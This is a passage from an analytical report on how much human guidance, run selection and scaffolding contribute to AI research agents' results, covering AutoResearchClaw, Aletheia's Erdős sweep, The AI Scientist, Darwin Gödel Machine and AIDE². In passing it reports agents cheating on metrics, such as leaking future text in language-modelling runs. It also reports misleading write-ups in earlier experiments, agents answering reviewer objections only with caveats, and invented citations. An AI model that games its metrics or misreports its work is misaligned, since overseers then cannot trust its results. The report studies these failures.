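The arithmetic is more useful in reverse, for working out how reliable each step has to be. To complete ten independent tasks in a row half the time, an agent needs a 93% chance of success on each one, including retries. For a hundred tasks, it needs 99.3%.

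### Early and late guidance in AutoResearchClaw

OpenAI's data cannot show what would have happened without the interventions. *AutoResearchClaw* includes an experiment that comes closer to showing this, because it varied the human input while keeping the research topics the same. The system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from defining the scope to checking the citations of a finished paper. The researchers ran it on ten small machine-learning topics, such as comparing ways of combining several models. They chose topics whose experiments could run in under ten minutes on one processor core.

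Each of the ten topics was run under seven modes of human involvement. Papers were scored from 1 to 10 and counted as accepted at 5 or above. The averages exclude the runs that produced no valid paper, so the last column counts accepted papers out of all ten topics.

| Mode | Where guidance entered | Valid papers | Mean score | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
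| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | The Gate-Only stages, plus hypotheses, analysis of results and paper draft | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight stages at the boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages, mostly as plain approvals | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
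| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, paper draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

The number of interventions predicts the result poorly. Step-by-Step had guidance or approval at 23 stages and did clearly worse than CoPilot, which had six. Gate-Only, Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment each had three interventions, but Gate-Only produced five accepted papers and the other two produced three each.

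Early and late guidance each led to three accepted papers from ten topics, so neither was clearly more important. Early guidance made the experiments feasible. On the topic of combining models, for instance, it cut a design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60 and prescribed suitable statistical tests. Late guidance kept the conclusions in line with the measurements. It also led to a higher average score among the valid papers, 5.08 against 4.28, but that average excludes the failures, and late guidance came too late to help a run that had no usable results.

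Early and late guidance worked much better together than separately. Compared with Full-Auto, early guidance alone raised the mean score by 0.25 and late guidance alone raised it by 1.05, but CoPilot, with both, raised it by 3.24. Removing late guidance from CoPilot therefore leaves about 8% of the gain, and removing early guidance leaves about 32%. A human check on the design adds little if the paper then overstates the results, and careful writing cannot make up for an experiment that measured nothing.

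One topic that shows what the guidance contained was a comparison of cross-validation methods, which estimate how well a model will handle new data by holding back part of the existing data. In Full-Auto mode, all eight methods produced identical results, with zero bias and zero variance. An automatic checker flagged this, but the run continued and produced a paper that could not answer its research question and scored 4. The paper passed the system's check for invented numbers because the zeros were real measurements.

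In CoPilot mode, the guidance was to check that the methods produced different results, make sure the slowest method fitted the time budget, and avoid claims about anything missing from the logs. The resulting paper found real differences and scored 8. This guidance went well beyond permission to continue, because it identified the likely fault and what to check, although it did not supply the finding. The automatic run had already detected the same fault but lacked a decision to stop and fix it.

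A second comparison used 25 topics and graded only the experiments and their analysis, from 0 to 1. CoPilot scored 0.648 and Full-Auto scored 0.596. Nearly four fifths of the difference came from the analysis of results, and very little came from writing or running code. This fits the complaints OpenAI's researchers made about judgement.

### How far to trust the comparison

In these experiments, the researchers scripted the expert guidance before the run, instead of having experts watch it and respond, and varied the stages at which the system received the guidance. A live expert could have responded to surprises, but might also have misread a result or lost patience. The script also resembles instructions that the researchers could have put in the task specification. If they already knew how automatic runs tended to fail, the guidance contained lessons from those failures.

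The grading is a bigger problem. In the cross-validation example, the scores of 4 and 8 came from the pipeline's own quality check at stage 20, which is also one of the points where CoPilot received guidance. If the other scores came from the same check, part of CoPilot's advantage may come from guidance on how to satisfy that check. The comparison on 25 topics is more reliable in this respect, because two separate AI reviewers graded each result and human experts checked a subset. Human guidance made a smaller difference in that comparison.

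Chance probably accounts for some of the pattern too. Full-Auto and Post-Experiment were identical for the first thirteen stages, since neither received guidance before the analysis of results, yet one mode produced valid papers on eight of the ten topics and the other on six. Most invalid runs in the experiment failed at the drafting stage, where the system stops if it has no usable measurements, and the cause usually lay in earlier stages. A difference of two topics can therefore arise without any difference in early human input.

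Step-by-Step's poor result is especially hard to explain. According to the paper, every mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered. Step-by-Step covered every stage, so it should have received everything CoPilot did, plus some approvals. The researchers suggest that the extra approvals added noise without information. But approving a stage should leave it unchanged, so luck seems at least as likely to explain much of the two-point gap.

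The intervention counts are also inconsistent. The results table lists 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29. The experiment is still decent evidence that well-placed guidance can help more than a large number of approvals, but it is weak evidence about exactly where to place that guidance. Models newer than the GPT-5.3-codex used in the benchmark may also need less of it.

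### "Is step 3 right?"

Suppose an agent has written a twenty-step proof and a reviewer asks only, "Is step 3 right?" If reviewers ask such questions only about steps they doubt, the agent can narrow its search from twenty steps to one, even though the reviewer has supplied no mathematics and hasn't said that anything is wrong. The question then belongs in the same category as a judgement that something is wrong.

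If the reviewer asks the same question about every step, the question gives the agent no information about the proof, and a simple program could ask it. A practical test is to repeat the run, asking that question about all twenty steps. If the agent still finds the mistake and leaves the sound steps alone, it didn't need the reviewer to choose the step. If it finds the mistake but also "corrects" several sound steps, it was relying on the reviewer to tell it which step to change.

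### Restarting a stalled run

Restarting a run by hand after a server crash barely weakens the evidence about the AI's research ability, because a rule such as "if there is no output for thirty minutes, resume from the last saved state" could do the same job. But until somebody writes that rule, the run cannot continue by itself after a crash, and the research cannot be called self-sustaining.

Agents can also stall while the machines are working, for instance by repeating variations of an experiment that has already failed. A person who restarts the run for that reason has judged the line of work hopeless, which is a much larger contribution than restarting after a machine failure. The contribution is larger still if the person deletes the agent's notes on the failed idea or picks an earlier point to resume from, because the agent then starts in a direction that a person chose. A log might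 describe all of these interventions as "restarted", so it would be more useful if it also recorded why the person acted and what the agent could see afterwards.

### Advice from a second AI

Advice from another AI is not human involvement, even when it supplies part of the answer. People can still count the run as unassisted, but the demonstration then tests the two AIs together, so they should not attribute the result to the first model alone.

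Some evidence suggests that AI advice can partly replace human advice. AutoResearchClaw has panels of three AI agents, such as a "Contrarian" that looks for weaknesses, which criticize hypotheses and results from different standpoints. In a test without human guidance, the researchers ran each topic three times and kept the best score. Removing the panels lowered the average of these scores from 5.62 to 4.25 and the number of accepted papers from three to one.

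*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison from drug design. It describes a system that revises its own goals as it searches for useful molecules, and in which an AI can also replace the human adviser. In one mode, scientists help analyse the results and set new goals. In another, they comment only on the analysis. In the third, AI handles both the analysis and the goal-setting.

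When the system searched for antibiotics with only its initial goals, it optimised antibacterial activity so strongly that many of the molecules were poor drug candidates. In the fully automatic mode, an AI analyser detected this conflict and found that the top molecules contained too many chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly, a pattern experts usually need a systematic review to find. Another AI component then added a score for metabolic stability, which experts later confirmed was correct. All three modes produced candidates that combined high predicted activity with drug-like properties. In this case an AI could largely replace the human critic during the run, although people had chosen the problem and the initial goals.

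People can still influence a run when one AI consults another. A researcher who decides when to consult the second model, rewrites the question or forwards only the sensible replies is steering the run. The second model may also have information that people supplied for the run. An AI reviewer that has been given the correct solution can pass on a human hint as easily as a person can, so the record of a run should include the information the reviewer had as well as its replies.

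Good advice is also useless if the agent does not act on it. In the shadow evaluations, the agents responded to an AI reviewer's objections only by adding caveats. A supervisor could have refused to let them continue. A laboratory could give an AI reviewer the same power, but it would first need to know how often the reviewer blocks good work or lets bad work through.

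## People choosing which results to pursue or report

People can shape research without sending the agent any messages. If a laboratory starts forty runs, doesn't intervene in any of them, and then decides which ones matter, most of the judgement in the project may lie in that choice.

People may choose which outputs to report (*selection for reporting*) or which output the next run builds on (*selection for continuation*). If Zimmer and colleagues had run their optimizer agent forty times and published only the best run, readers would overestimate how often the agent succeeds, but the improvement to Muon would still be the agent's work. If they had instead started forty more runs from the best optimizer, and another forty from the best of those, their choices would also have contributed to the final optimizer.

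Verifying results takes the same skill as selecting them, so the two differ in how people use the verdict. As a rule of thumb, people were verifying rather than selecting if they would have published the same material and started the same next run after the opposite verdict.

| What people do after checking the outputs | Kind of involvement | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every output with its verdict | Verification | Readers learn how often the system succeeds |
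| Publish only the outputs that pass | Selection for reporting | The system looks more reliable than it is |
| Start the next run from an output that passes | Selection for continuation | Later results depend on human judgement |

### Five cycles of forty runs

Suppose that 5% of an agent's runs produce a good result, and that the runs succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one run in forty is good is

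1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

If an agent succeeds in one run out of twenty, a laboratory that runs it forty times independently and shows only the best run has an 87% chance of having a success to show. That success is still evidence that the agent *can* do the work, and a company that only wants a better optimizer may be willing to pay for twenty runs per success. But anyone who takes the published run as typical will badly overestimate how often the agent succeeds.

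Reporting only the best result also exaggerates the improvement when scores are noisy. If forty runs make no real improvement and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best run will score about 2.2 points above the baseline on average. Repeating that run with new random seeds is an easy way to check whether the improvement is real.

Selection for continuation has a much larger effect, because it compounds. Suppose the research needs five successive cycles to succeed, and each has to build on a good result from the one before:

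| Runs per cycle | How the laboratory picks one | Chance of success per cycle | Chance of getting through five cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No choice | 5% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 40 | At random | 5% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 40 | A perfect selector | 87% | About 1 in 2 |

The last two rows use the same agent and the same amount of computing, so the whole difference comes from the choice of runs. The person has to read 200 results but makes only five decisions, each of which consists of naming a run. A log of the project would list 200 runs without hints or steering. Without the person, the project would almost certainly fail in its first cycle, but to a visitor it would look as if AI systems were doing all the research and each generation was building on the last.

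The example is harsh in assuming that one bad result ruins everything after it. A good researcher eventually notices that a result doesn't hold up and goes back. The agents in the shadow evaluations were poor at this, so the assumption may be close to accurate for current systems.

### The sweep of 700 Erdős problems

Real success rates are hard to find because people tend to report only the successes, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) point out. Google DeepMind's test on the Erdős problems is a valuable exception. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved conjectures, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website since 2023. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, the paper by Feng and colleagues, describes how the team spent one week of December 2025 giving all 700 problems then listed as open to Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model.

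| What remained | Who or what narrowed it down | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | | 700 |
| Potentially correct answers | Aletheia's own verifier | 212 |
| Answers that could be graded right or wrong | Mathematicians, who found 12 ambiguous | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | Mathematicians | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | Specialists | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, full or partial | Specialists, after searching the literature | 5, later 4 |

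Mathematicians who mostly worked in other areas first cut the pool quickly to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined. Since 27 is fewer than the 63 correct answers, the quick pass must have set aside many that were correct but beside the point. The other eight of the 13 were not new. In five cases Aletheia had found a published solution, and in three it had apparently rediscovered one.

On the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao, the team prominently reported the failures as well as the successes. The grading therefore served as verification for readers of the whole table, but it also selected which results reached people who heard only that an AI "addressed 13 open problems".

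Dividing 13 by 700 gives 1.9%, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against treating this as the rate at which the system proves things. The survey explains that the 13 combine new solutions with old ones that the system located, and that nobody had independently established that all 700 problems were open. On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and found none.

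The figure of 13 out of 200 is more useful for judging automation. Only 6.5% of the gradable answers that passed the AI's own filter correctly answered the intended question, which is close to the 5% in the forty-run example. Without human graders, a system that built on its own approved answers would have started from a wrong or irrelevant one more than nine times in ten. The filter still helped a great deal, because the team could not have read answers to all 700 problems, but it is unknown how many good answers it rejected.

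Feng and colleagues spent the most time establishing whether a problem had already been solved and whether Aletheia's solution answered the question Erdős had meant, which was harder than checking the proofs. Before these checks, they counted nine new solutions. Problem 397 turned out to be nearly identical to an exercise from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the mathematical olympiad. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that Bloom's site had accurately copied from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then explained that Erdős himself had misstated it there.

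Part of the problem was the task specification, which left out the site's definitions, so Aletheia often used another valid meaning of a technical term. Better instructions would presumably have turned some of the 50 technically correct but pointless answers into useful ones, or at least into clear failures. The agent also ran on a November 2025 model, substantially weaker than the one available two months later, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

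The specialists judged that none of the new solutions deserved a paper by itself. But mathematicians working with Aletheia and Deep Think later generalized one of them, the solution to problem 1051, in a paper. Recognizing which of 212 answers deserves a follow-up would be as important for a self-sustaining system as producing that answer.

The eigenweights paper, which DeepMind's team graded A for autonomy, also involved selection. Feng and colleagues say that it grew out of a spontaneous success in a wider test on research-level problems, and that the AI made no progress alone on most of those problems. The grade doesn't show how many other problems the team tried. For First Proof, the team did publish both of its runs, along with a headline score that took the better answer to each problem.

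### Three manuscripts for one workshop

People chose both which results to pursue and which to submit for the AI Scientist's workshop paper. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report that they prompted the system with the broad theme of a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The system then generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers, and people selected the most promising outputs at each stage. Three of the developers, Yutaro Yamada, Robert Lange and Shengran Hu, chose the submissions after reading many of the finished papers and checking their code. Nobody edited the text, the code or the ideas.

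The developers applied three criteria: the idea had to fit the workshop, the code had to run and correctly implement the idea, and the manuscript had to follow the required format. A program could check the formatting, and a language model could probably judge the fit. Checking the code is much closer to research judgement, because the system often implemented the main idea incorrectly. A reviewer who reads only the paper could easily miss this error.

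Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. Only one of the system's three manuscripts passed the acceptance threshold, with scores of 6, 7 and 6. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it if the developers had not withdrawn it.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. If three typical human papers each had a 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time, and on average two would. One acceptance out of three is therefore no better than the usual result for human papers, even though these three had already been selected as the best of a larger pool. The theme also helped, since the workshop sought interesting negative results and the successful paper reported one. At almost any other venue, a failed idea would count against a paper. The developers reviewed the three papers themselves and concluded that none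 would have met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32%.

Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering affected only the cost, because without it the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others. This is a fair reply to the claim that people wrote the paper, and the acceptance shows that the system could, at least once, produce a paper good enough for a workshop without human editing. But somebody would still have had to find the three papers among the others before they were much use to the workshop or to a later research cycle. The acceptance therefore doesn't show how often the system produces such a paper or whether it can tell when it has.

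The team submitted to no other venue and reported both rejections, though it didn't have to disclose them. Kirgis and colleagues warn that because AI-written papers are cheap to generate, a developer could submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, thirty submissions would produce at least one acceptance 96% of the time.

### Handing the choice to an AI

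If an AI could choose which results to pursue or report as well as people do, a laboratory could leave those choices to it and lose little. The AI Scientist already uses a language model for some of them. At the end of each experimental stage, the model compares versions of the experiment and picks one as the starting point for the next stage. People chose among whole ideas and manuscripts.

The developers also built an Automated Reviewer, which combines five AI-written reviews into a decision to accept or reject. They tested it on human-written papers submitted to ICLR, including papers from 2025 that the underlying model could not have seen. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%, the same as the human figure from the NeurIPS experiment with two committees. But the Automated Reviewer accepted more papers of both kinds, passing 83%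 of the good ones and 52% of the bad ones, compared with 48% and 17% for the human committees.

When good results are rare, passing bad ones is the costlier mistake. Take 1,000 runs of which 50 are good, and let each reviewer pick at random from the runs it passes:

| Selector | Good runs passed | Bad runs passed | Chance that a pick is good | Chance of five good picks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
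| None | 50 | 950 | 5% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Automated Reviewer | About 42 | 494 | 8% | About 1 in 360,000 |
| Human committee | 24 | About 162 | 13% | About 1 in 28,000 |

Neither is close to the perfect selector. Even a reviewer that passed every good run could pass only about 0.6% of the bad runs if nine in ten of its picks were to be good.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for both human and AI reviewers. Many failed runs are easier to recognize than a slightly substandard conference paper, and a selector can take the highest-scoring run instead of any run that passes. The two groups also reviewed different sets of papers, so the comparison between them is rough. Still, the human row suggests that a few hours of reading by an outsider isn't enough either. The developers who chose the AI Scientist's submissions had the code and knew how their system tended to fail.

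Choosing between research proposals is harder still, because there are no results to examine. Anthropic's benchmark for this, TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), has 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research and tests whether a model prefers the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Although Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agree, it estimates that a human researcher would match the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. If 32 proposals competed in a knockout tournament and the better one won each match 77% of the time, the best proposal would win all five of its rounds about 27% of the time. Human taste is therefore a fairly noisy standard for an AI to match, and a model that matched it perfectly could still favour proposals that would fail.

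*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a newer benchmark, avoids this weakness by scoring the outcome. A model decides which experiments to run, and a second, fixed AI writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each of the eight tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' level with about 2.3 times less computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The comparison favoured the humans, because it used the best expert attempt on each task but the average of the model's runs.

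The models also chose which of their results to report. Each could nominate one submission as its official result, seeing only validation scores, and the evaluators then scored that submission on hidden test data. An AI auditor flagged no cheating in the official submissions of the current leading models. That is encouraging after the misleading write-ups in earlier experiments, though here the evaluators controlled the scoring, so the models had less room to mislead.

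TasteVal is strong evidence that an AI can choose the next experiment once somebody has fixed the problem and the metric. Jaffe and Sherburn also count choosing interesting problems as part of research taste, but they did not test it, and they deliberately picked tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify. A laboratory deciding which of forty unrelated findings to pursue with its next month of computing gets no such feedback until the month is over.

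In September 2026 OpenAI still left that decision to people, and in November it described humans as central to AI development (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). This is evidence about how the company works, and OpenAI might keep people in that role for safety even if its models could replace them. But its researchers also complained about the agents' judgement, which suggests that people's choices still improve the research.

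The removal test could show how much the researchers' choice of result mattered if a laboratory continued the research for several cycles from that result, from one an AI chose and from one picked at random.

### Many cheap attempts and a good metric

One can argue that human taste will soon stop mattering, however well AI imitates it. Anthropic describes its weak-to-strong agents as a way to turn computing power into progress on alignment. If varied attempts are easy to run and a reliable metric ranks them, a simple program can pick the best one, and good taste only reduces the number of attempts needed.

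With a perfect automatic selector, raising the number of runs per cycle from 40 to 97 raises the chance of success per cycle from 87% to 99.3%. At that rate, the research would get through 100 cycles in a row about half the time without a person choosing any results. Ding and colleagues find that AI discoveries are most trustworthy in this situation, where an external check decides what counts. In FunSearch, for example, a language model proposes programs and an evaluator runs them. This combination has produced mathematical advances.

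Extra attempts help only if they differ from one another. If an agent always succeeds on 5% of problems and never on the others, forty attempts at a problem are no more likely to succeed than a single attempt. The teams in the August study that converged on a few methods probably gained less from each extra run than the formula implies.

The effect of making more attempts also depends on the metric. More attempts help when the metric is sound, but they make the selected result worse when it has a flaw. Suppose that one run in a hundred finds a way to cheat that beats every honest score. The chance that the top result is a cheat is then 33% with 40 runs per cycle and 98% with 400.

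Even a metric that nobody can game may measure the wrong thing. In the Erdős sweep, a perfect automatic proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers and kept the 63 correct ones, but only 13 of those 63 (21%) answered the intended question. Feng and colleagues note that formal verification cannot establish what Erdős meant or whether someone had already solved the problem.

The argument therefore holds for problems such as making a training script faster, where the score is nearly the whole goal and a fresh test exposes most cheating. It is much weaker for deciding what to work on next, because a better score on one problem is little evidence of whether another is worth starting. Anthropic similarly argues that automating well-specified problems would let researchers spend their time on vaguer, riskier bets, which it says most need human judgement.

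## Scaffolding built by people

When a program picks the best of forty runs, a person has already decided how it should choose. That decision is part of the scaffolding, but it does not appear in a log of interventions made during the research.

### The parts of a research agent

The AI Scientist is a convenient example because Yamada and colleagues published its prompts and settings. This table describes the version that starts without human-written code.

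| Part | Purpose | In The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Set the model's role, task and standards | Ask for ideas that a university laboratory could afford to test |
| Tools | Let the model act on the world | Searching the literature, running Python code |
| Memory | Keeps earlier results available | A journal of each experiment's code, results and errors |
| Sub-agents | Divide the work | One model proposes ideas, another writes code, a third examines plots |
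| Checking steps | Catch faults before work continues | An unclear plot marks an experiment as faulty |
| Code templates | Supply a working experiment to modify | None in this version |
| Infrastructure | Provides machines, accounts and time limits | One hour per experiment, up to 15 hours per paper |

Some of these parts contain no research, such as the code that restarts a failed program. Others contain a good deal of research judgement, in the form of rules like those doctoral students learn from their supervisors. The AI Scientist has to work through four stages in a fixed order: get a simple version running, tune its settings, run the main experiments, and then remove components one at a time to see which matter. It cannot finish tuning until training has stabilized and the code has run on at least two datasets. Its prompts also contain a test for a good idea, which should stem from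 "a simple and elegant question, observation, or hypothesis". When the model looks for faults in an experiment, it is instructed not to complain about statistical rigour, because a later step will deal with that.

Much simpler scaffolding can also contain human judgement. *MLE-World* (2026) describes AIDE, a machine-learning agent that most later ones build on. AIDE writes a few draft programs, repairs the ones that fail, and then keeps improving whichever program has the best validation score, making one change at a time. The one-change rule, which the Zimmer framework also imposes, is a principle of experimental method.

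If a researcher typed "now remove each component in turn" in the middle of a run, that would count as steering. The same instruction does the same work if someone wrote it into the workflow a year earlier, but nobody counts it. (It may also do harm, as when a fixed sequence of steps made Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents perform worse.)

### Laboratory equipment or a hint in advance

An AI's discovery should still count as its own when people built the general scaffolding, just as a chemist's discovery still counts when someone else built the spectrometer. Scaffolding that people build once and reuse unchanged on many problems is unlikely to contain the answer to any particular one.

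Scaffolding tuned to one task is closer to a hint. If Zimmer and colleagues had given their optimizer agent a ready-made tool for normalizing momentum, the run would still have been unassisted, but the agent would have started with the main finding.

Four questions help to tell the two apart:

- *When did people build it?* Scaffolding that existed before anyone chose the task cannot contain lessons from it.
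- *Had the builders seen the task?* People who have watched an agent fail at a task can write the remedy into a prompt, perhaps without meaning to give anything away.
- *Does it work on new tasks?* Suppose a scaffold raises an agent's success rate from 20% to 60% on the tasks its builders used, but only from 20% to 30% on fresh ones. A quarter of the gain carries over, and the rest was probably specific to the original tasks.
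- *Could an AI rebuild it?* If a model could write an equally good scaffold from a general description of the job, people contributed little that a machine could not have supplied.

A scaffold rule can come from failures on the tasks being tested and still contain nothing specific to them. For the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues used a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw and allowed themselves only changes that would suit machine-learning research in general. In earlier pilots on the same two research questions, they had seen the agents commit to an approach too early. They therefore barred the agents from writing a paper during the first 48 hours unless a sub-agent judged that they had explored enough. This rule resembles a supervisor's general advice more than a hint, and both agents still settled on an approach early.

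When judging whether an agent deserves credit for a result, the most important fact about its scaffolding is whether it was specific to the task. For self-sustaining research, it matters more whether an AI could rebuild the scaffolding, because even the most general equipment breaks or goes out of date. In the shadow evaluations, for example, people had to fix a bug that crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models. Their patch restarted the agent with a short summary of the error and a pointer to its files. This happened 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time.

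### The same model in two scaffolds

The most direct way to measure what scaffolding contributes is to keep the same model and change the software around it. Feng and colleagues did this with Aletheia, the mathematics agent from the Erdős sweep. Aletheia's three sub-agents are a generator that writes a solution, a verifier that looks for flaws, and a reviser that repairs them. They repeat this process until the verifier approves a solution or they reach a preset limit on attempts.

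The design relies on the observation that language models often detect mistakes they missed while writing a solution if they check the finished solution separately from the reasoning that produced it. Feng and colleagues suggest this may happen because training rewards guessing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong answer look well supported.

One experiment compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think running on the same base model. On the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, Deep Think solved 8, using about twice as much computing per problem. By the removal test, about 62% of the results survive without Aletheia's scaffolding. This figure is probably too low because the comparison left out any problems that only Deep Think would have solved, but the extra computing favoured Deep Think. Deep Think also has its own method for exploring several ideas in parallel,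 so the experiment compares two scaffolds and cannot show what the bare model would have done.

Feng and colleagues also gave Deep Think the prompts behind five research papers to which their AI systems had contributed. Using about the same total computing as Aletheia, Deep Think essentially reproduced the AI's contribution to three of the papers, though with a weaker bound for one. It failed on all three prompts for the eigenweights paper. The AI apparently needed a human-designed scaffold to produce that paper's mathematics, a need that the A for autonomy does not reflect.

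Aletheia's scaffold still looks much more like general equipment than a hint for a particular problem, because the same design worked on olympiad problems, doctoral-level exercises and open research questions. Huang and Yang had used a similar arrangement of solver and verifier to bring GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A loop of writing, checking and revising is also simple enough that a current model could probably build one. However, part of Aletheia's strength comes from training rather than the scaffold. The model still invented citations when it had internet access, and improved after extensive training in using search tools.

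### The AI Scientist with and without templates

In the template-based mode of The AI Scientist, people supply code that reproduces a simple training run, along with one or two example ideas. The system proposes variations and edits the code for up to five experiments per idea. One template trains diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, on simple two-dimensional patterns. Yamada and colleagues explain that researchers had studied such low-dimensional data less, which left room for interesting contributions. The people who wrote the template therefore supplied a judgement about where a discovery was likely, as well as working code. Another template covers language modelling, which many researchers have already optimized, so real improvements were hard to find. The system often cheated by leaking information about future text into the model.

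In the template-free mode, the system writes its first program itself instead of starting from a human-written template. But people also added the four fixed stages and a tree search that develops many versions of an experiment in parallel, and they switched to newer models. With so many differences between the two modes, comparing them can't show how much the templates contributed.

Some task-specific help also remained. The writing prompt for the workshop papers named the workshop, explained its interest in negative results and included advice on each section. For one of the three submissions, people chose real-world datasets, including one on crop pests, and changed the idea prompt to favour fields such as agriculture. They then picked the one idea out of 136 that suited the pest data. Choosing the data and then an idea to match it is a much larger concession than the writing prompt, which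 is fairly small because human authors also read a workshop's call for papers.

The scaffolding could not do the research by itself, either. With the same diffusion template, the Automated Reviewer gave papers an average score of 2.97 when Claude Sonnet 3.5 ran the system and 1.3 when Llama 3.1 405B did. A score of 5 is a borderline acceptance.

### When scaffolding gets the blame

Poor scaffolding can also make a capable model look worse than it is. Before the shadow evaluations, two thirds of the collaborators surveyed thought the scaffold's limits might explain a failed run. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the question about tabular data with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex.

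The two runs had mostly the same failures but differed in other ways. Sol tested its ideas on a real dataset whose contents had shifted, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Sol also spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, while Opus had left most of its budget unspent. Because the model and the scaffold changed together, either could have caused these differences. The shared failures are better evidence of a weakness in current models, but both scaffolds gave the agent nearly the same instructions, so a flaw in those instructions would have affected both runs.

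Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold, using the results and logs of the pilot runs. The model read too much into single examples and swapped rules throughout the scaffold without fixing the main problems. On this attempt, an AI could not do the scaffold builders' job, but it had only a handful of failed runs to work from and no score to show whether a change had helped.

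### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AI systems have done better at rewriting scaffolding when they could test each change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that edits its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with an experiment:

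1. It starts from an archive containing one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files.
2. A program picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few descendants have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
4. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
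5. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a test based on real software repositories, compared with 20% for the first agent. The new features included more precise editing tools and a workflow that attempts a task several times and picks the best solution. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write all the modifications, progress soon tapered off, so better scaffolding seems to have helped the agents improve it further.

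Zhang and colleagues argue that the improvements are general, but their evidence is mixed. On Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages, the starting agent scored 14.2%, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9%, and the agent developed on Polyglot itself scored 30.7%. So 89% of the gain carried over from one benchmark to the other. In the opposite direction, the agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the starting agent, which is only 15% of the gain from developing an agent there. By the test of new tasks, one scaffold was mostly general and the other mostly specific. (The two experiments tested their agents with different models, which may explain some of the asymmetry.)

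### AIDE²

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, apply a similar idea to machine-learning research. They work at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE. Their system, AIDE², consists of two nested loops:

1. In the outer loop, one agent reads the earlier versions of a research agent and their grades, and rewrites the best version.
2. In the inner loop, the rewritten agent works on a fixed set of research tasks with a fixed budget in dollars. It can see a public score while it works.
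3. The system scores the agent's final solutions on hidden data. The agent's grade is the average, g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T, where r_t is the hidden score on task t and T is the number of tasks.
4. The rewritten agent becomes the new version to improve only if its grade beats the previous best.

In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Among other changes, the final agent used much shorter prompts and switched strategies regularly, so that it was less likely to get stuck refining one approach. It also did well on benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

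| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent convincingly improves on the starting agent, but the evidence that it beats two years of human work is weaker. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, its lead over the human-built agent is small enough that it could be due to chance. On ALE-Bench, the human-built agent did no better than the starting agent, so it was a weak comparison there. WeatherBench 2 had a single task with three repeats.

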